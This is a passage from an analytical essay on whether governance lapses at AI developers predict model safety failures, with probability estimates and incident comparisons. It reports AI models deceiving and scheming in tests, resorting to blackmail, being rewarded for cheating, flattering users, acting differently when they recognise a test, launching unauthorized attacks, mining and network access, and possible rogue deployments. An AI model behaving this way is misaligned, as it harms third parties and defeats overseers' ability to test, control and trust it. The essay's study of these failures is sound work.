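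Alibaba's low governance grade seems unrelated to the incident. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers said the company had "properly addressed" it. Like OpenAI, Alibaba first saw a security problem and only later recognized a problem with the model. The known consequences were much smaller than in OpenAI's case, and Alibaba's account comes entirely from the team responsible. The agents' environment was evidently not secure, so "sound process" describes the investigation better than the original precautions.

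### Anthropic's disclosed failures

Anthropic, which has the best governance grade, has also disclosed faults. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived more than other models Apollo had studied. Anthropic attributed this largely to that version's tendency to follow harmful instructions. It also found that it had accidentally left out some of the training data meant to prevent such compliance, and it corrected the problem before release.

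A mistake of this kind can happen at a careful company, and here the outside test worked as intended. But Anthropic's decision to release the model deserves the same scrutiny as OpenAI's. The final model still resorted to blackmail in most runs of a test scenario, and Anthropic released it, arguing that the behavior was rare outside extreme situations and did not amount to a major new risk. This decision differs from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o mainly because Anthropic had measured the fault, though not fixed it, and published its reasoning in advance.

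About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the security standard it was going to apply to the model, so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the company's systems. Anthropic announced the change in its revised policy. No theft of the model's weights is known to have followed, but under Vaughan's theory, relaxing a limit just before it takes effect is the sort of lapse that counts as a warning.

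Other incidents involve how people used Claude more than Claude's own aims. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about thirty organizations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified those affected and published a report, though critics wanted more technical detail. Reports have also connected Claude to the targeting system used in the February 2026 American strikes on Iran. One strike hit a school in Minab, and most of the dead were schoolgirls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that a human had made the final decision. Nobody has established that Claude made an error, so the strike can't count as a known technical failure, but it is evidence that a developer may be unable to find out how its model performed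 in its highest-stakes uses.

Google DeepMind also ranks near the top. A father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot drove his 36-year-old son to suicide, and the claims remain unresolved. Google says Gemini identified itself as an AI and referred the man to a crisis line many times. No public evidence connects this case to the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Weakened pause commitments

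All four of the best-graded companies have retreated from promises to stop development if their models became too dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In early 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe as mere "consideration" of a pause, depending on what competitors do. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping while others went ahead would not help anyone.

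OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and remain more protective than the competitor. The institute's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own framework. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to discount the reviewers' wording more than their findings, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks.

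Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Their support depends on other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify.

Nobody has traced a model fault to any of these weakened pause commitments. A weaker commitment changes an outcome only if a model reaches the danger threshold and the company continues when it would otherwise have stopped. The wording is an uncertain guide to what a company will do. In July 2026, OpenAI halted training of the model behind the attack and delayed other training runs, even though it had already weakened its commitment. But it acted after the harm had occurred, and a pause commitment is meant to take effect before harm occurs.

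Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model in February 2026. OpenAI disputes this. If the watchdog is right, OpenAI violated a legal duty, but the watchdog doesn't identify anything the model did wrong in its claim.

### Where a decision connects the lapse to the fault

The table sorts the main cases by how well the evidence connects the governance lapse to the technical failure. Several classifications depend on the company's own account.

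| Case | Lapse | Failure | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety check skipped or warning set aside** | | | |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Release despite testers' doubts | Flattery of users | OpenAI's account |
| Grok, May 2025 | Bypassed review | Unprompted political claims | xAI's account |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Tests continued after alerts | Agents attacked another company | OpenAI's report; explains the escape more than the motive |
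| Meta's chatbots | Staff warnings allegedly overridden | Sexual chats open to minors | Court filings, which Meta disputes |
| **Lapse and fault merely coincided, or no fault is known** | | | |
| OpenAI, 2023–2024 | Board crisis and exit agreements | None traced to them | None |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No safety report | Hitler posts by the existing chatbot | None |
| Four companies, 2025–2026 | Weakened pause commitments | None traced to them | None |
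| **Fault arose despite a fairly sound process** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4, early version, 2025 | None known, apart from a training mistake | Deception in tests | Testing caught it before release |
| Alibaba's ROME, reported in 2025 | No known override | Unauthorized mining and network access | None |
| **Unclear** | | | |
| Grok, July 2025 | Weak control of changes | Hitler posts | xAI blames a code update |
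| Grok, January 2026 | Permissive design and slow repair | Sexualized images | Likely, but no known internal warning |

The lapses with a documented or alleged connection to an incident involved a review, a test or a warning about a particular product. Lapses in board structure, employment contracts and public pledges have no such connection. This agrees with the evidence from other industries, but investigators can connect a skipped review to a fault much more easily than a change of directors, so part of the pattern is unavoidable. If a weaker board slowly led to thinner testing, the record would probably show only the thin testing.

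Outsiders also learned of these lapses at very different times. They knew about OpenAI's board crisis, exit agreements and weakened framework long before July 2026, but they learned about the June 27 alert two months after it happened, from a report that OpenAI wrote because of the attack.

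## How far a governance lapse should change the estimate for an AI developer

Outsiders could connect the June 27 alert to the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI published a detailed report. They usually learn of a lapse without such a report, so they can only adjust their estimate of how likely the developer's models are to be unsafe. The correlations from other industries give a rough idea of how large that adjustment should be.

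### Turning a correlation into a probability

Imagine ranking many organizations twice, once on governance and once on technical safety. Suppose the two measures are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of them. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the chance that both measures fall in their lower halves as 1/4 + arcsin(*r*)/2π, a result that the mathematician Stieltjes already knew in 1889. Half of all organizations are in the worse half on governance, so doubling this figure gives the chance that one of them is also in the worse half technically:

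1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Here *r* is the absolute value of the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. With no correlation, the chance is 50 percent. It is about 60 percent for a correlation of 0.30 and 65 percent for 0.45, the strongest in the 2010 survey of nuclear plants. The likelihood ratios are about 1.5 (60 divided by 40) and 1.85 (65 divided by 35). Even with the stronger correlation, about 35 of every 100 badly governed organizations would be in the better half on technical safety.

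An extremely poor governance record is more informative than a merely poor one. For an organization in the worst tenth on governance, the same assumptions give a 71 percent chance of being in the worse half on technical safety if the correlation is 0.30, and 81 percent if it is 0.45. These figures are less reliable because they depend on the bell curve holding at the extremes, where studies have few organizations to test it on.

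A single news story should usually count for less than the formula implies. One lapse is a noisy sign of how well a company is run, whereas the nuclear survey averaged dozens of answers at each plant. Suppose reported lapses have a correlation of 0.5 with the real quality of governance, and governance has a correlation of 0.30 with engineering. If that is the only connection between lapses and engineering, their correlation is 0.15, the chance is 55 percent and the likelihood ratio is 1.2.

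### Turning a ratio into an estimate

To apply a likelihood ratio, an assessor converts the starting estimate to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. An estimate of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 1.5 makes the odds 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent.

| Evidence about the developer | Likelihood ratio | Estimate starting at 10% | Estimate starting at 50% |
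|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak board (rough hospital figure) | 1.1 | 11% | 52% |
| Worst result from a new inspector (device plants) | 1.3 | 13% | 57% |
| Poor governance, correlation of 0.30 | 1.5 | 14% | 60% |
| Poor governance, correlation of 0.45 | 1.85 | 17% | 65% |
| Release against a failed safety test (illustrative) | 5 | 36% | 83% |

Nobody has measured the last ratio. It would be right if, for example, 25 percent of developers with seriously unsafe models had released a model despite a failed test, compared with 5 percent of other developers. A high figure is plausible because the failed test is evidence of a fault, and the release suggests that nobody fixed it. But the ratio can't be much higher than the ratio for failing the test alone, which is at most 2 if half of all safe models also fail.

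The starting estimate matters as much as the ratio, and it depends on what counts as unsafe. If "unsafe" means that a model sometimes cheats on programming tasks, the estimate for every leading developer should already be close to 100 percent, so no lapse can raise it much. If it means that a model will cause a disaster this year, an assessor might start at 1 percent, and a ratio of 5 would raise that to about 5 percent. A 5 percent risk could still justify strong action because the harm would be so large.

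### Several lapses with one cause

Critics often list many lapses, but the ratios can be multiplied only if, among developers with equally safe models, having one lapse doesn't make another more likely. In that case, five lapses with a ratio of 1.5 each would have a combined ratio of 7.6, enough to move an estimate from 50 to 88 percent. Lapses at the same company rarely meet this condition.

In the earlier hypothetical industry, where a shortage of money was the only link between lapses and faults, one lapse raised the chance of a fault from 25 to about 33 percent. Suppose each further lapse is also three times as common at companies short of money. Two lapses then raise the estimate to 37 percent, and five raise it to almost 40 percent, the rate among companies short of money. More lapses can't raise it past 40 percent, because the outsider is already nearly certain that the company is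 short of money and can learn nothing else from its lapses. Treating the five lapses as independent evidence of a fault and multiplying their ratios would have given 68 percent.

An assessor should therefore group lapses by their likely cause and count each group roughly once. The firing of OpenAI's chief executive, the staff revolt and the replacement of the board, for example, were one episode. A board dispute and a skipped test in different years, reported by different people, would be more informative than three stories about the same dispute.

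Engineers can make the same mistake in the opposite direction. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organizations that multiply small failure probabilities for separate components and then ignore the tiny result. If haste weakens a developer's filters, monitoring and containment all at once, all three are much more likely to fail together than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

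### Why a clean record is weak evidence

Many lapses never become public, so finding none is less informative than finding one. Suppose, as before, that 60 percent of developers with unsafe models have broken a public pledge, compared with 30 percent of the rest. If an assessor could see every broken pledge and a developer had broken none, the estimated probability that its models are unsafe would fall from 50 percent to 36 percent. But if only one broken pledge in five becomes known, 88 percent of the unsafe developers and 94 percent of the others appear to have clean records. Because those shares are so close, a clean record lowers the estimate only to 48 percent.

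Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's theory to AI and argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, so even an honest record of compliance can be misleading. In the disasters they examine, both the people who raised concerns and the managers who overruled them followed proper procedure.

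Taken to an extreme, this argument would make governance useless as evidence, because lapses and compliance would both count as signs of drift. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that revised safety policies and departures of safety researchers could also come from an organization that is learning. They propose a partial test. A developer that is learning should change its policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalizing deviance should change them after moves by competitors. OpenAI's clause about competitors' releases and Anthropic's conditional pause fit the second pattern, but two revisions are far too few to show that either developer is normalizing deviance. A developer may also have a good reason to consider its competitors if stopping while they continue would not reduce the danger.

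### Whether the industrial evidence carries over

The measured ratios in the table come from hospitals, factories and nuclear plants, and may not apply to AI for several reasons. The least serious is the small number of companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms building the most advanced systems. With so few firms, nobody can precisely measure the correlation between poor governance and safety failure, but that doesn't make the true correlation any smaller.

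Rapid change weakens the link between governance lapses and later safety failures. At the chemical company, safety climate predicted the more severe incidents for only about three months. AI developers replace their models and change their software quickly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. A two-year-old lapse is therefore poor evidence about a new model unless the habits behind it have lasted.

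The immaturity of alignment science is a more serious problem. A careful nuclear operator can find corrosion on a reactor lid because engineers know what it looks like. Suppose good testing in a mature industry finds 90 percent of faults and poor testing finds 50 percent. The careless company then leaves five times as many faults in place. If the best available tests for a new kind of fault find only 30 percent, and poor ones find 10 percent, the careless company leaves only about 1.3 times as many. Barkett and colleagues point out that engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, whereas AI researchers often can't tell a worrying anomaly from normal behavior. This makes the situation more alarming, as they say, but for every developer, so it doesn't help tell careful developers from careless ones.

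Developers' similar training methods also weaken the link, because they give models from different companies some of the same faults.

The main argument for applying the industrial evidence to AI developers is that people still decide which tests to run, how many staff to assign and when to release. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI systems are less novel than their developers tend to assume, and that technology companies often have the conditions that precede disasters in other industries, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news." In one of their examples, the developers of a model to select patients for extra care used past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

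In that case, a human decision caused a technical fault, but this is weaker support for judging a company by its governance. Kroll and colleagues report that the developers were explicitly concerned about bias and still missed the problem. A company with no governance lapses could easily have made the same choice.

The industrial ratios should therefore apply best to faults that a known test or safeguard would have stopped. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly because staff restarted tests in an environment they had reason to distrust, a mistake familiar to nuclear and chemical engineers. For faults that nobody yet knows how to find or prevent, such as a well-hidden tendency to seek reward, the ratio is probably closer to 1.

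### The "hot mess" prediction

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compare AI failures with industrial accidents. The researchers, several of them from Anthropic or its fellowship program, put the same questions to models at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it always chooses the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the share of error that comes from variance, runs from 0 if every error is the same to 1 if the errors are entirely scattered. It measures the type of error, not the amount, so a model can make fewer mistakes while its error-incoherence rises.

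The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AIs will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehavior, but are less likely to pursue an unintended goal consistently. In a blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. In the paper's ethics statement, they suggest putting more effort into preventing such accidents, instead of only defending against coherent malicious behavior.

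Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but argues that this advice doesn't follow from them. The method needs tasks with a known right answer, and many serious failures happen where there is none. Kinne is most worried about "epistemic drift," in which a model's answers stay consistent and pass the usual checks while gradually departing from reality. An organization that prepared only for scattered errors would miss it. Kinne doesn't measure how common it is, and has founded a company with a method for detecting it. But the objection to the inference is sound, because results from tests with answer keys can't show which failures will dominate elsewhere.

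Hägele and colleagues concede part of this, writing that they need well-defined targets and that an AI pursuing a bad goal its developer trained into it remains a problem. If the training goal is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face fits this exception better than the main prediction, because about 700 agents took part in the same attack and the main model had been rewarded for cheating during training.

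The comparison with industrial accidents also provides less evidence about governance than the phrase suggests. Hägele and colleagues use it for failures that look random, whereas investigators at Texas City found years of neglected repairs. They did not compare well-run AI developers with badly run ones, so their results can't show which have more accidents. The results do suggest one way that governance could matter. If errors are scattered, a developer can catch many of them with repeated checks, monitoring and containment, all of which need staff and money. In one experiment, averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers. But averaging can't help once an agent has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a file.

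### Distrusting the developer or testing the model

Some people think poor governance justifies distrust by itself, because outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims. Brundage and colleagues offer the best support for this view. Most outside evaluators have only the access that ordinary users have, and companies decide which results to publish. An auditor who knows how a company makes decisions can better judge how far to trust the other information it provides.

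Distrust of a developer's test reports can have a large effect on the estimated chance that its model is unsafe. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. If an honest developer reports that its model passed, an estimate of 50 percent should fall to 18 percent. If the developer would report half of its failures as passes, the estimate should fall only to 39 percent. Evidence that a company has misled people about its tests is therefore important, but it only makes a reported pass less reassuring and can't push the estimate above 50 percent. Most governance lapses are not evidence of that kind. A director's conflict of interest, for example, is weak evidence about whether the safety team reports its results honestly.

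Brundage and colleagues also explain how a sound test can give a misleading picture of a company. An auditor may examine the main public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. A later change to the model's tools or filters can make the result obsolete. A model that behaves safely alone may cause harm as part of a larger system. Good security around a public product is little help if thieves can steal the model's weights from a poorly protected internal server.

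Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that legal rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models, partly because dangerous properties are hard to define and may emerge during training. Their argument supports scrutinizing the whole company, but it isn't evidence that badly governed companies build worse models.

The opposing view is that people should judge models by testing them. In the example above, a failed test has a ratio of 8 (80 divided by 10) and would raise an estimate from 50 to 89 percent, far more than poor governance would. Tests can also reveal differences between models from one company, as the blackmail experiment did with OpenAI's.

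Tests are less useful when a model recognizes them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which models that reasoned openly about being tested took fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase such actions. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for signs that models would sabotage safety research. Its test environment mostly looked real, but the tasks themselves could still give the test away. If half of the unsafe models that would have failed pass because they recognize the test, a pass lowers the estimated chance that a model is unsafe only from 50 to 40 percent, even if the developer is honest.

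A good result in one setting may also mean little in another. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing cited its flight-control software's good record on a military tanker as evidence that the software was safe on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently.

Direct tests are a better guide than governance when outsiders can run them on the model people will use and the fault is common enough to measure. A business choosing between two coding models should compare their test results and pay little attention to their makers' boards. Governance is more useful for judging what outsiders can't test, such as internal models, models that don't exist yet, and whether managers will stop after a bad result. A regulator deciding how closely to watch a company over the next few years should look at how it handled earlier warnings.

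### What to ask for first

An assessor with limited time should begin with the records of one recent release. These records should cover the tests the developer planned, every result including the failures, what the developer changed in response, and who approved the release. They are useful under both views because they contain direct evidence about the model and show what managers did with it. The assessor should ask for documents that staff wrote before the release, because hindsight can distort later accounts. Asking every developer for the same records would also start to show how common governance lapses are among companies whose models have caused no known harm.

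Training records and incident logs should come next. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they could search training runs for worrying behavior and check whether the training tasks encourage it. Evaluators with that access might have noticed that OpenAI was rewarding a model for copying software it was supposed to recreate. Staffing, computing power for safety work and release deadlines are also worth checking before board minutes, since the industrial evidence on money and pressure is fairly strong.

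Some of this access already exists. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that evaluators for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication. The evaluators concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. An outsider could not have learned this from the companies' governance grades.

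Even a thorough audit requires some trust in the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level. A company's refusal to give auditors access, like a missing safety report, should normally leave the starting estimate unchanged. Refusal is stronger evidence when several competitors have already agreed to the same request, because ordinary worries about secrecy are then less likely to explain it.
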